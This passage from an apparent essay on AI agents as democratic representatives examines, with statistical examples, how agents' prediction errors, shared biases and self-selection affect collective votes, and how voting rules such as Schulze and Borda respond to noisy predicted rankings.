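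An agent therefore seems to do well when a new question resembles one its user has already answered. If the nurse has discussed the flats by the station, her agent can probably predict her view of a second housing scheme. It has much less relevant information when the council proposes facial recognition cameras.

### Why agents' opinions resemble one another

Most opinions on Habermolt come from agents that join a discussion without consulting anyone. Low and colleagues checked whether these opinions were more alike than those that followed an interview on the topic. They turned each opinion into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared every pair of opinions in the same deliberation by cosine similarity. For two lists **u** and **v**, this is

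**u** · **v** / (|**u**| |**v**|)

which equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge.

The average similarity was 0.745 for 766 opinions that agents wrote by themselves and 0.649 for 33 opinions that followed a topic interview. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 agents began with the words "Technical safety governance is", although all but one of the agents had a substantial profile. Another 107 opinions came from agents that users ran on their own systems, presumably with a wider range of models, and these were just as similar, at 0.747.

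This is suggestive, but there were only 33 opinions, and their users had chosen both the topic and the interview. These users may have had more distinctive opinions to begin with. Similar opinions may also be accurate, since users may really agree with one another. Interviews were associated with more varied opinions, but Low and colleagues had no opinions that the same people had written unaided, so we can't tell how varied those would have been.

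Longer profiles did not help agents write more distinctive opinions. Among 772 opinions that agents wrote by themselves, those from longer profiles were slightly more similar to the rest (correlation 0.15). This may be because users with long profiles are a narrower group of people, but the finding agrees with the larger studies, in which the relevance of the information seems to matter more than its quantity.

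Part of this homogenisation comes from trying to guess each person's vote correctly. Suppose agents have the same information about each of a hundred people, 60 of whom would vote yes. The best guess for each person is yes, so all hundred agents vote yes and 60 of them are right. If each agent instead voted yes with a probability of 60 per cent, the votes would be about as varied as the people's, but the agents would be right only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 per cent of the time on average.

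Park and colleagues' results suggest, as a rough estimate, that most of the variety missing from a well-informed agent's answers would be lost by any method of prediction. They trained an ordinary statistical method, with no language model, to predict the same survey answers, and its predictions varied 85 per cent as much as people's real answers. The language model's predictions varied 87 per cent as much when it had the interview and survey, and 70 per cent as much when it had only demographics.

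The rest comes from the model's own habits. A model that knows nothing about a person still has a default answer, and information about the person moves it only part of the way. If the default is *m* and the user's true answer is *x*, the agent answers

*m* + *w*(*x* − *m*)

where *w* is the weight, between 0 and 1, that it gives to what it knows about her. The agents' answers then vary only *w* times as much as the users'. Peng and colleagues found signs of a low weight. On a scale from 0 to 1, their twins' answers were on average 0.175 from those of a model that knew nothing about the person, but 0.252 from the person's own. They were closer still, at 0.132, to those of a model with only demographic facts, so even the move away from the default was largely towards a stereotype.

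With longer interviews and a newer model, Park and colleagues found the reverse. Their best-informed simulations matched the person 73 per cent of the time and the default 64 per cent. But attitudes in these simulations still followed ideology too closely. The average correlation between ideology and other attitudes was 0.26 among participants, 0.38 in the best-informed simulations and 0.57 in simulations given only demographics. Conservatives who want stricter gun laws, or socialists who oppose abortion, are more common among voters than among their agents.

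The later stages of training may make this worse. Kinzinger and Hartmann cite 2026 work by Binz and colleagues, who found that, across several families of models, training a raw language model to be a helpful assistant makes its behaviour less like people's.

### Whose agents make the most mistakes

If agents lean towards a default, the people furthest from it get the worst representation. In the formula above, the error is (1 − *w*)|*x* − *m*|. With a default of 6 out of 10 and a weight of one half, an agent correctly reports 6 for a user whose answer is 6, but reports 3.5 for a user whose answer is 1. The correlation between agents' reports and users' answers would still be perfect, so researchers who measured only correlation would miss the problem.

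In the Brazilian experiment, all six models predicted liberals better than conservatives or centrists, and college graduates better than others. The sample contained more liberals, but the differences remained after Gudiño-Rosero retrained the models on equal numbers from each group. Peng and colleagues found that twins were more accurate for people with more education and income, and for political moderates.

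Better information reduces most of these differences. The table shows the percentage-point gap in agreement between the best-predicted and worst-predicted groups in Park and colleagues' study, next to the same gap in people's own consistency.

| Groups by | Demographics only | Interview and survey | People's own consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political ideology | 7.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Education | 6.9 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
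| Income | 3.7 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Religious attendance | 2.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

The remaining gaps in accuracy between groups are no larger than the gaps in how consistently people answer. The simulations were least accurate for people who had not finished high school and for households with less than $10,000 a year, and these people also changed their own answers most. This explains part of the difference, but an agent is still more likely to cast a vote its user would not have cast when that user is poor. The figures for these groups are also uncertain. Only about 24 of the 1,052 participants had not finished high school, far below their share of the population.

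Interviews alone made accuracy more equal in some respects, but they doubled the gap between racial groups, from 1.8 to 3.6 points. They also made moderates the political group that the simulations predicted worst, whereas Peng and colleagues had found moderates easier to predict. Scoring may explain this disagreement, since partial credit favours people who answer near the middle of a scale.

### Better models, longer interviews and more questions

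Replacing GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5 raised agreement on the survey by about four points on average. When agents had both the interview and the survey, agreement rose from roughly 68 to 73 per cent, which closed about two-fifths of the remaining gap to people's own consistency. Newer models will probably close more of it. But Claude Opus 5.5 improved by about as much when it had only demographics, so it predicted answers better in general but was hardly any better at using what people had told it.

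Longer interviews bring diminishing returns. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80 per cent of each transcript, leaving the equivalent of 24 minutes, agreement fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. In the German study, too, extra answers helped less and less. The Park result is encouraging for the nurse, who gave her agent twenty minutes, but her interview was about housing and transport, while the shortened transcripts still touched on many parts of a person's life.

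How the agent stores what it learns makes a modest difference. Simulations that used a list of bullet points instead of the full transcript kept 91 per cent of the interview's advantage over demographics. But Kinzinger and Hartmann got better agreement from every model when they supplied a person's past answers word for word rather than a written portrait. A free-text profile like Habermolt's may therefore lose some detail from the original answers.

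Agents can also learn from other people's answers. Park and colleagues trained an open model on the interviews, surveys and answers of four-fifths of the participants, and its answers then matched those of the remaining fifth 75.2 per cent of the time. This was the study's best result, but the training required hundreds of people to answer the same questions that the model would later answer for others. A town that had already asked hundreds of residents about the flats would have less need for agents to predict what the rest think.

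The simplest remedy is for the agent to ask the user when it is unsure, but this works only if it can recognise when it is likely to be wrong. For 200 participants, Park and colleagues had the model assign a probability to each possible answer. The probabilities were well calibrated: answers given a 70 per cent chance were right about 70 per cent of the time. However, a model that always gives the national percentages is also calibrated, even though it doesn't distinguish between individuals. The researchers therefore measured how much better the probabilities were than the sample's overall percentages, on a scale where 0 means no better and 1 means perfect. The model scored 0.03 when given demographics, 0.21 with the interview, and 0.28 with the interview and survey.

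The simulations in that study could not ask people anything, but asking might improve agreement. Suppose an agent is right 72.8 per cent of the time and asks its user about a fifth of the questions. If it picks them at random, agreement rises to 0.728 + 0.2 × 0.272, or 78 per cent. If it asks only where it would have been wrong, agreement reaches 93 per cent. A calibrated agent would fall between the two. On the 50-hour ballot, answering a fifth of the questions would take the user ten hours.

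### Questions without a settled answer

People answered about a fifth of the survey questions differently when asked again only two weeks later. Some will have misread a question or clicked the wrong box, and some will have changed their minds. Others probably had no firm opinion on either occasion. An agent can't predict an answer that the user makes up on the spot, however much data it has, because that answer doesn't exist beforehand.

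An agent can make loosely held opinions look firm. When Park and colleagues ran the interview-based simulations twice, Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same answer 96 per cent of the time, while the people it simulated did so 80 per cent of the time. GPT-4o's answers had varied about as much as people's do. Claude Opus 5.5, the newer model, is a more accurate representative, but anyone who tested it by asking the same question twice would overestimate how sure its user was.

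Asking the user does not fully solve this, because the building height the nurse gives may depend on whether the agent has just mentioned the housing shortage or the shadow over the playground. The agent could first tell her the main arguments on both sides, but then it would be shaping her opinion as well as reporting it.

An agent could also report that its user has no opinion. Habermolt allows this in a written opinion but not in a ranking, where the agent must put one statement above another even if its user has no preference between them.

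## Whether agents' errors cancel out across a population

The fourth premise of the case for AI representatives is that combining agents' positions preserves people's views. The simplest test is a yes-or-no vote, where combining positions just means counting them. An agent that gets a quarter of its votes wrong serves its user poorly, but those errors may matter less to a council that needs only the total. Wrong votes in opposite directions may offset one another, as with the agents' guesses about the height of the building.

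### Noise and bias

Statisticians divide the error of an estimate into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the estimate would miss on average if someone repeated the whole process many times. Variance is how widely the results would scatter around that average. Adding agents reduces the variance but does nothing about the bias. If *n* agents make independent errors, each with variance σ², the variance of their average is σ²/*n*, which almost vanishes for a million agents. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of *c*, the variance is instead

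σ² × (*c* + (1 − *c*)/*n*)

If each agent's error has variance σ² and any two agents' errors have correlation *c*, the variance of the average error never falls below *c*σ², however many agents there are. With a correlation of only 0.02, the errors of a million agents cancel out no better than those of 50 independent agents.

Agents that run on the same model and lean towards the same default answers are likely to share errors. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), which reviews research on simulated survey respondents, cites work by Boelaert and colleagues, who found that a model's answers on a topic tend to vary little and lean strongly in one direction, which changes unpredictably between topics.

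### A million agents and two patterns of error

Suppose 52 per cent of a city's million people want to allow flats on station car parks. The city votes on the question, and each person's agent votes for them without asking. The table compares agents that misreport both sides equally often with agents that misreport supporters more often than opponents.

| | Even errors | Uneven errors |
|---|---|---|
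| Share of supporters misreported | 20% | 25% |
| Share of opponents misreported | 20% | 15% |
| Yes votes cast for supporters | 416,000 | 390,000 |
| Yes votes cast for opponents | 96,000 | 72,000 |
| Reported support | 51.2% | 46.2% |
| People whose agent votes correctly | 80.0% | 79.8% |

If agents misreport supporters and opponents at the same rate, the majority still wins. The errors do not cancel completely, and the lead shrinks from 4 points to 2.4, because there are more supporters than opponents to misreport. But equal error rates below 50 per cent cannot reverse the expected result. In a group of 100 people with 52 supporters, the same agents would report a majority against the flats about one time in three, but among a million people with the same split, the chance is negligible.

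With uneven errors, the flats lose, even though almost exactly as many people have an accurate agent as with even errors. A smaller difference between the error rates than the one in the table can also change the result. If agents misreport 15 per cent of opponents, the majority flips once they misreport more than 17.7 per cent of supporters. Researchers who publish only an overall accuracy of 80 per cent therefore leave out what readers need to tell whether the agents would get the result right.

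The uneven agents have a bias of −0.058, and its square is 0.003364. The variance from random errors is about 0.00000016, some twenty thousand times smaller. To express this as a sample size, one can ask how many randomly chosen people would give an equally large mean squared error. For a random sample of *n* people the bias is zero and the variance is 0.52 × 0.48/*n*, so

*n* = 0.2496 / 0.003364 ≈ 74

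Together, the million agents with uneven errors are about as accurate as a random sample of 74 people, compared with about 3,900 people for the million agents with even errors, whose bias is only 0.8 points.

### Repairing the total

The city can correct the total if it knows how often the agents err in each direction. Let *p* be true support, *q* reported support, *a* the share of supporters whom agents misreport and *b* the share of opponents whom they misreport. Then

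*q* = *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*, and therefore *p* = (*q* − *b*)/(1 − *a* − *b*)

For the uneven agents, this gives (0.462 − 0.15)/(1 − 0.25 − 0.15) = 0.312/0.60 = 0.52, the true figure. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from a test that sometimes gives false results.

To find *a* and *b*, the city could ask a random sample of residents how they would vote before showing them what their agents did, then compare the answers. Both rates would then be estimates, and dividing by 0.60 would magnify their errors. With 1,000 residents, the corrected figure would have a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points. The correction works, but here it would be less accurate than ignoring the agents and counting how those 1,000 residents said they would vote, which would have a standard error of 1.6 points.

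A different calculation makes better use of the agents. In the city as a whole, 84.4 per cent of the people whose agents vote yes really support the flats, as do 24.2 per cent of those whose agents vote no. The sample can estimate these two shares, and the city can then apply them to all the agents' votes:

0.462 × 0.844 + 0.538 × 0.242 = 0.52

The standard error is now about 1.3 points, the same as that of a poll of roughly 1,570 people. The million agents have added as much precision as 570 more interviews would.

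In general, agents used in this way multiply the effective size of a human sample by 1/(1 − *r*²), where *r* is the correlation between people's real votes and their agents' votes. The next table applies this formula to an evenly divided public whose agents err equally often on both sides.

| Agents' accuracy | Correlation | What 1,000 checked people are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 1,040 people |
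| 80% | 0.60 | 1,560 people |
| 90% | 0.80 | 2,780 people |
| 95% | 0.90 | 5,260 people |
| 99% | 0.98 | 25,250 people |

The digital twins in the 19 studies by Peng and colleagues had an average correlation of 0.20 with their human counterparts, so they would add very little. Under the table's assumptions, agents would need to be right about 85 per cent of the time to double the value of the people who checked them.

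The saving would be greater if a city could measure the error rates once and apply them to many later votes. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) gives a worked example of a political survey that would need 100 people in each of two groups. After calibration, 123 model answers replace the 100 people in each group. But the calibration uses 500 pairs of human and model responses, so it is worthwhile only if it can be reused for other surveys. The finding by Boelaert and colleagues makes such reuse doubtful, because if the direction of the bias changes unpredictably between topics, a correction measured on housing could make the result worse on policing.

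None of these methods corrects an individual vote. The uneven agents misreport 130,000 supporters and 72,000 opponents, and all 202,000 still have a false vote in their name after the repair. The city knows roughly how many people its agents have misrepresented, but it can identify only those in the sample. An election officer would also have to announce that the flats had won with 46.2 per cent of the ballots. A government may accept such a calculation as advice, but would find it hard to defend as the result of a binding vote.

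### When only some people have an agent

So far, everyone in the city has had an agent. In practice, some people would decline one, and they might vote differently from the rest. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed exactly how much error this kind of self-selection causes. If a dataset contains *n* of the *N* people in a population, the difference between its average and the true average is

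ρ × √((*N* − *n*)/*n*) × σ

The first factor, ρ, is the correlation between a person's answer and whether the data include that person. Random sampling keeps ρ extremely close to zero, but nothing keeps it there when people choose whether to be included. The second factor depends on the share of people missing from the data, and the third, σ, is how much people's answers vary.

Suppose 42 per cent of supporters of the flats have an agent but only 38 per cent of opponents do, and every agent is perfectly accurate. About 401,000 agents vote, and they report support of 54.5 per cent instead of the true 52. The correlation ρ is only about 0.04, yet the 2.5-point error is as large as one would expect from a random sample of about 400 people.

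Meng used a large 2016 survey of American voters to estimate a ρ of about −0.005 for people who said they would vote for Donald Trump, meaning they were very slightly less likely than other voters to appear in the data. Even with a correlation that small, 2.3 million such responses, or 1 per cent of eligible voters, would estimate Trump's support no better than a random sample of about 400.

The population is also larger than in the city, which makes the problem worse. The error from self-selection is ρ√(*N* − 1) times the standard error of a random sample of the same size, so it grows with the population even when ρ stays the same. Population size hardly affects the error of a truly random sample, as the earlier comparison of legislatures showed.

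A larger dataset also makes a biased estimate look more certain, which Meng calls the big data paradox. Someone who treated the million uneven agents as a random sample would report a standard error of 0.05 points, when the true error is 5.8 points, more than a hundred times as large.

If everybody has an agent, *n* equals *N* and the error from self-selection disappears, which is an advantage over open meetings and online consultations. But Meng's identity assumes that the recorded answers are true, and an agent's vote is partly a guess, so agents can introduce an error about what people think.

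*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) separates these two errors using data from the 2016 American National Election Studies. Language models received the demographic profiles of 2,286 real respondents and rated the two main parties as those people might. About 97 per cent of the error came from wrong ratings and less than 3 per cent from the mix of people. The researchers expected this because they had matched the simulated people to the real ones. A scheme that gave everyone an agent would also leave nobody out, so any remaining error would come from the agents' answers.

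### How many people a language model is worth

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, imagine a language model as a call centre staffed by a hidden group of people chosen at random from the public. Each request to the model reaches one of them. Someone who calls a million times learns very precisely what that group thinks, but learns what the public thinks only as well as a sample the size of the group allows.

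The method estimates the size of the hidden group using questions that real people have already answered. For each question, the model generates some simulated answers, which are used to calculate a range in which the public's average should lie. With more answers, the range narrows around the model's own average until it no longer contains the real one. The estimate is the largest number of answers at which the range still contains the real average on nearly all the questions, divided by a constant because the ranges are deliberately wider than usual. The estimate is larger when the model is less biased.

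On 385 opinion questions from Pew Research Center surveys, GPT-4o did best of eight models, and its answers were as informative as a survey of about 58 people. For predicting whether pupils would answer mathematics questions correctly, no model matched a survey of more than about 20 people. These figures depend more on the questions a model does badly on than on its typical performance, because the method requires the ranges to hold for about 95 per cent of questions. All eight models are now old, but a better model would raise the figures only by being less biased. Huang and colleagues stress that generating more answers doesn't remove the gap between a model and the public.

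They tested citizen simulations that knew only people's backgrounds. Personal agents know more about their users, so they may be less biased. However, a study of European attitudes suggests that a model's accuracy about a group is a poor guide to its accuracy about individuals. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, gave two small open models descriptions of real survey respondents from 30 countries and had the models answer 42 questions as each person. The models barely predicted differences between individuals within a country. They predicted differences between countries somewhat better, but the countries whose averages they estimated well were not the ones where they predicted individuals well.

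Most of the models' success in matching country averages came from being given the country's name. When the descriptions contained only basic demographic facts, the typical correlation between simulated and real country averages was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52, and further details about the person brought no consistent gain. The models seem to have answered from a general assumption about each country. An average of neighbouring countries' real survey results, with no language model, estimated a country's level of support more accurately than any version of the simulation.

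The same study includes an example of an error that adding more agents cannot average out. On some questions, the answer scale had only numbers, and the models ranked the countries backwards because they misread which end was which. When Wang labelled the ends of the scale in words, the reversal disappeared. If a million agents misread a ballot this way, they would report the losing side as the winner by a wide margin, and the result would look certain.

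### Adding agents to a small sample

A biased source can still improve an estimate if the alternative is noisy enough. This probably explains the most encouraging population-level result, from Gudiño-Rosero's Brazilian experiment, which examined how well a small subset of its 267 participants could represent them all.

Gudiño-Rosero measured each proposal's popularity by its win rate, the share of its pairings in which people chose it. He then compared the win rates from a sample with those from all 267 participants, using *R*², the square of the correlation between them. A random 5 per cent of participants, or about 13 people, gave an *R*² of around 30 per cent. Language models trained on those people then predicted the choices of a fifth of the remaining participants from their demographic details. With these predictions, *R*² rose to about 75 per cent. When the sample was 25 per cent of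 participants, the models raised *R*² by only 7 to 10 points. He concludes that the models help when the sample is smaller than about 30 per cent of the group.

One would expect this from the division into bias and variance. Thirteen people made roughly 430 choices among 67 proposals, so each proposal appeared in only about a dozen pairs and its win rate could easily be off by 14 points. Predictions that were right about 70 per cent of the time could make such estimates less noisy. As the sample grows, its noise shrinks but the models' bias remains, so the predictions help less.

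The experiment is a limited guide to national votes for two reasons. Its population was only the 267 volunteers, so the results do not show how well the method would estimate Brazilian opinion. Also, *R*², like any correlation, would still be perfect even if a model moved every win rate halfway towards 50 per cent.

One result favours personal agents over simulations. GPT-3.5 improved the estimates more by predicting further choices by people who had already made some than by predicting new people's choices from demographics alone. Gudiño-Rosero suggests that a person's earlier choices contain more useful information than a demographic profile.

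### Voting rules that withstand bad predictions

When a ballot has more than two options, the damage from errors also depends on the voting rule. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) study systems that learn each voter's preferences from examples, predict how that voter would rank the options in a new decision, and apply a voting rule to the predicted rankings. They developed the theory while working with a non-profit that distributes donated food. Donors, recipients, volunteers and employees each made about a hundred choices between pairs of organisations that might receive a donation. The resulting models predicted such choices correctly about 90 per cent of the time.

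They wanted a rule that would usually give the same result with predicted rankings as with true ones. To analyse this, they assumed that each predicted ranking follows the Mallows model, in which the probability of a ranking is proportional to

φ^*d*

where *d* is the number of pairs that the prediction puts in the wrong order and φ, between 0 and 1, sets the amount of noise. Under this model, an agent often confuses two options that its user ranks next to each other but rarely confuses the user's favourite with the option the user likes least.

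This harmless-looking pattern can reverse a majority. Suppose agents rank five statements, and φ is 0.25. An agent then swaps neighbouring statements 20 per cent of the time, but swaps the first and last only about 1 per cent of the time. Sixty per cent of people rank the statements A, B, C, D, E, and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, D, E, A. In truth, A beats every other statement by 60 to 40. Agents for the majority often swap A and B, because their users rank the two next to each other. Agents for the minority almost never do, because their users rank A last. The share of agents that put A above B is therefore

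0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.01 ≈ 0.48

and B wins. The agents' errors are independent and all have the same amount of noise, yet on the choice between A and B the result is just like the vote on the flats with uneven errors.

Kahng and colleagues prove that for every rule that follows consistent pairwise majorities, there are cases where, with enough voters, noise reverses the order of two options almost every time, even when the true majorities are large. These rules include the Schulze method, which Habermolt uses to choose its winning statements.

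Noise affects the Borda count much less. With five options, it gives four points to a voter's first choice, three to the second, and so on down to zero. Kahng and colleagues prove that if two options' average scores are far enough apart, the chance that noise swaps them falls exponentially as voters are added. In their simulations with 100 voters and 40 options, the Borda count never swapped a pair at low noise, and at higher noise it mostly swapped options with close scores.

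In the example with five statements, a Borda count of people's true rankings gives B an average of 3.4 points and A 2.4. With the agents' predictions, the averages are 3.2 and 2.3, so B still wins. But 60 per cent of people prefer A to every other statement, so majority rule would choose A. The Borda count's stability therefore doesn't help a group that wants the majority's favourite.

The proof also assumes that voters' errors are independent of each other. That is a reasonable starting point for the food charity, which trained a separate model on each person's choices, but less plausible for agents that share a language model. If every agent ranks a vaguely worded statement one place too high, the statement's Borda average rises by one point however many voters there are.

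### Agents for people who do not vote

In *Generative AI Voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) tested how errors affect real elections, including when voters abstain. They used US presidential elections and a 2023 vote in the Swiss town of Aarau, where residents decided how to divide a public budget among 33 projects. Language models filled in a ballot for each voter using survey information such as age, political interests and preferred kinds of project.

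The match between a person's choices and the model's was 82 per cent for the US elections, which had two options, 27 per cent for a survey in Aarau with five projects, and 5 per cent for the real vote with 33 projects. Even so, the models' ballots often produced winners similar to those from people's ballots, though how similar depended on the rule for choosing winners.

Many cities use a greedy rule, which funds the most popular project, then the next, until the money runs out. Aarau used the method of equal shares, which gives each voter an equal share of the budget and funds a project if its voters can pay for it from their shares. With equal shares and another proportional rule, Phragmén's, the winners chosen by people and by models matched by 69 per cent on average, 31 per cent higher than with the greedy rule.

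Majumdar and colleagues conclude that fair voting rules make AI representation safer, but some of this advantage comes from how they measured it. Equal shares tends to choose many cheap projects, and having more winners raises the measured match. When the researchers counted only as many winners as the greedy rule had chosen, the advantage fell to 21 per cent. Equal shares is also less sensitive to changes in who votes. With 80 per cent of voters missing and no agents to replace them, it still chose 84 per cent of the same winners. Even inaccurate agents can therefore appear to represent a town well under such a rule, because many of the same projects would have won without them.

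The researchers also removed the ballots of people who seemed likely to abstain because of low political engagement, weak digital skills or distrust of institutions, and had models vote in their place. These people had voted, so the true result was known. In one test, agents replaced 94 of the 126 less engaged voters in a group of 252. Under the method of equal shares, agents standing in for less engaged voters recovered up to 50 per cent more of the lost match with the true result than agents standing in for randomly chosen voters.

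The likely reason is that when a particular kind of person doesn't vote, the result becomes biased against the projects they like. In that case, agents mostly restored winning projects that had dropped out. When the missing voters were random, there was less bias to correct, and agents mostly removed projects that had won by accident. So agents may improve a group's overall result most where turnout is most unequal, provided their own bias is smaller than the bias from missing voters. However, people with little interest in politics who vote may differ from those who don't, and the models tested, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, are several generations old. A conventional machine-learning model also matched the voters slightly better than these models did.

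### When a small human sample does better

For a single yes-or-no question on which opinion is about evenly divided, agents with a bias of *B* are about as accurate as a random sample of 0.25/*B*² people. A bias of one percentage point is equivalent to a sample of 2,500 people, two points to 625, five points to 100, and ten points to 25. A council that wants only the average view and can reach a thousand randomly chosen residents should therefore survey them instead of using universal agents, unless it has good evidence that the agents' bias is below about 1.6 points, evidence it could get only by asking people.

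A sample also takes less of the public's time. Suppose a city of a million people has a ballot of three hundred questions, each of which takes ten minutes to study. If the city drew a new sample of a thousand residents for every question, the 300,000 answers would take an average of three minutes per resident. If each resident instead had an agent that needs a twenty-minute interview and consults them on one question in twenty, each would spend nearly three hours. Giving everyone an agent would be very wasteful if collective fidelity were the only aim.

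This comparison assumes that the people in the sample respond. Suppose the city is evenly divided and invites 5,000 people at random, and that 22 per cent of supporters reply but only 18 per cent of opponents. The roughly 1,000 replies will show 55 per cent support, an error almost as large as the uneven agents'. Uneven response rates are also a problem for citizens' assemblies.

Agents could help with this, because they would predict the votes of people who do not reply. The city could give more weight to respondents whose agents vote no, until the agents in the weighted sample split the same way as all the agents in the city. If agents misreport 20 per cent of people on each side, this would lower the estimate from 55 to about 53 per cent. Some error would remain, because the agents' votes only partly capture the difference between people who reply and people who do not.

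A city may also want to know what the residents of each neighbourhood think. If it has a hundred neighbourhoods of equal size, a sample of a thousand people includes only about ten from each, so the estimate for one neighbourhood has a standard error of 16 percentage points. In a neighbourhood of ten thousand people who are evenly divided over the flats, the uneven agents would be wrong by about 5 points. Even agents that would get the citywide result wrong therefore give a better estimate for the neighbourhood than the sample does, and the citywide sample can help to correct their bias.

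## How agents' positions become one decision, and whose agent counts for more

Adding up votes can't handle a condition like the nurse's bus stop. Someone has to merge hundreds of such conditions into a text the group can adopt, and hers may be lost even if her agent reported it perfectly. If the agents also argue or bargain over the text, some may win more for their users than others. The premise that combining positions preserves people's views therefore needs a separate test for written positions and negotiation.

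### Choosing a statement by ranking

On Habermolt, agents write candidate statements and rank them, and the Schulze method picks the winner. Suppose the candidates for the station car park are to build flats, to make a park, or to keep the car park. A hundred agents rank them as follows:

| Agents | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Flats | Park | Car park |
| 35 | Park | Car park | Flats |
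| 25 | Car park | Flats | Park |

The flats beat the park by 65 to 35, the park beats the car park by 75 to 25, and the car park beats the flats by 60 to 40, so every option loses to one of the others.

The Schulze method breaks the circle by comparing chains of victories, where a chain is only as strong as its weakest victory. The flats beat the park directly, with a strength of 65. The park reaches the flats only through the car park, by victories of 75 and 60, so that chain has a strength of 60 and the flats finish ahead of the park. The flats also finish ahead of the car park, because their chain through the park has a strength of 65 and the car park's direct victory over them has a strength of 60. The flats win because the rule in effect ignores the narrowest of the three majorities, the 60 of the 100 agents who would rather keep the car park than build flats.

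The winner depends on which statements are available. If nobody had proposed the park, the car park would have won by 60 to 40. An agent can therefore change the result by adding a statement that does not itself win. But adding a near-copy of an existing statement does not change which position the Schulze method chooses, as long as every agent ranks the two next to each other. This is useful when agents tend to write alike.

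### Broad support and specific content

Low and colleagues compared Habermolt's method with nine other ways of producing a single statement, using opinions from ten of its deliberations. In some, a language model turned all the opinions into a statement in one request, without any ranking by the agents. In others, the model wrote fifteen candidates for the agents to rank, or each agent wrote a statement starting from its own user's opinion. Several replaced the Schulze method with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each statement *i* a strength *s*ᵢ and picks the strongest. Under this model, an agent ranks *i* above *j* with probability *s*ᵢ/(*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ).

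Two small language models, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, judged how representative and how specific each statement was. For representativeness, each judge read an agent's profile and opinion and chose whether the statement or one from a standard single request suited that agent better. The score is the share of agents for whom the statement won, excluding those for whom the judge's choice changed when the two statements swapped places. The standard request scores 0.50 by definition. Specificity ratings ran from 1 for a bare principle to 5 for something that reads like a law. A statement that names an actor, an action and a binding detail such as a deadline gets a 4.

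| Method | Representative (GPT) | Representative (Claude) | Specific (GPT) | Specific (Claude) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One request, standard | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| One request for a specific statement | 0.26 | 0.87 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| One request for a strongly held position | 0.42 | 0.71 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Habermolt (agents write and rank, Schulze) | 0.62 | 0.93 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Habermolt's rankings, Bradley–Terry | 0.57 | 0.88 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
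| Model writes varied candidates, agents rank | 0.24 | 0.36 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Model writes strong positions, agents rank | 0.14 | 0.23 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Agents write from own user's view, agents rank | 0.20 | 0.37 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| The same, judge picks most acceptable of top three | 0.23 | 0.42 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| The same, judge picks most contentious | 0.13 | 0.11 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

Both judges found Habermolt's own statements the most representative, but also vague, even though Habermolt prompts its agents to propose specific statements and rank vague ones low. The statements scored about 2 for specificity, the score for a statement like "AI systems should be transparent and accountable", which doesn't say who must do what. Low and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off between representativeness and specificity. A statement that every agent recognises has to stay close to what they all share, and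 naming an institution or a deadline means taking a position that some of them reject.

The evidence for this trade-off is mixed, because the judge models gave different results for the specific statement. With GPT as judge, it was preferred to the standard statement for only 26 per cent of agents, compared with 87 per cent with Claude as judge. On Claude's scores, a group could get a much more specific statement than Habermolt's and lose very little support. The five methods at the bottom of the table produced statements that were both vague and unpopular, so vagueness did not guarantee support. Ten deliberations are too few to settle the matter, and no user was asked which statement they preferred. Low and colleagues suggest that a model could rewrite the winner in more specific terms, but this would add commitments that no agent had ranked.

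Agents may also agree too easily. In an experiment by Anthis and colleagues, agents of simulated people held 1,000 discussions to write rules for large groups of AI agents working together. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. The simulated people found the rule they most wanted in their own group's policy 90 per cent of the time, but they also found it 69 per cent of the time in the policy of a group where they had no agent. The 90 per cent figure is therefore not enough to show good representation, because most policies contained the same popular ideas. For example, 916 policies required human approval for some kinds of action, while only 35 protected an agent that reports a problem. The researchers then turned to dividing budgets, where giving more to one priority means giving less to another.

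### Several statements instead of one

A single statement is a poor summary of a divided town. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) proposes a short list of statements, each representing an equal share of the people. With 100 residents and five statements, each statement represents 20 residents. The statements may contradict one another, and a large group can have several statements.

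Their standard is called balanced justified representation. Let *n* be the number of people and *k* the number of statements. The list meets the standard if one can assign *n*/*k* people to each statement, give or take rounding, so that no group has a complaint. A group has a complaint if it contains at least *n*/*k* people and, for some rating θ, each member would rate the same other statement α at θ or higher but their assigned statement below θ.

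Suppose 20 night-shift workers would all give 5 out of 6 to a statement calling for the bus stop. At least one of them must then be assigned a statement she rates 5 or higher. The standard covers every possible statement, including ones nobody has written yet. But it guarantees little to the other 19 workers, and it would guarantee nothing to a group of only 19.

To produce such a list, a language model has to predict how any person would rate any statement. It also has to write a statement that makes the lowest rating within some group of *n*/*k* people as high as possible. The procedure assigns this statement to the *n*/*k* people who like it most, removes them and repeats with the remaining people.

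To see why this works, suppose a group had a complaint involving some statement α. The whole group was in the pool until its first member left, so the model could have written α in that round, and at least *n*/*k* people would have rated it θ or higher. The statement the model chose did at least as well by that measure, so that first member must have rated her own statement θ or higher, and the group has no complaint.

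This assumes that the model predicts every rating correctly and always finds the best possible statement. To measure how far GPT-4o falls short, Fish and colleagues had 100 Americans write about abortion and rate five sample statements from 0 to 6. The model predicted each rating from the person's written answers and their other four ratings, and was off by 0.93 points on average. When two people had rated the same statement differently, the model correctly predicted who had rated it higher 83 per cent of the time. It had good material to work with, because the typical participant had spent 26 minutes writing about this one topic.

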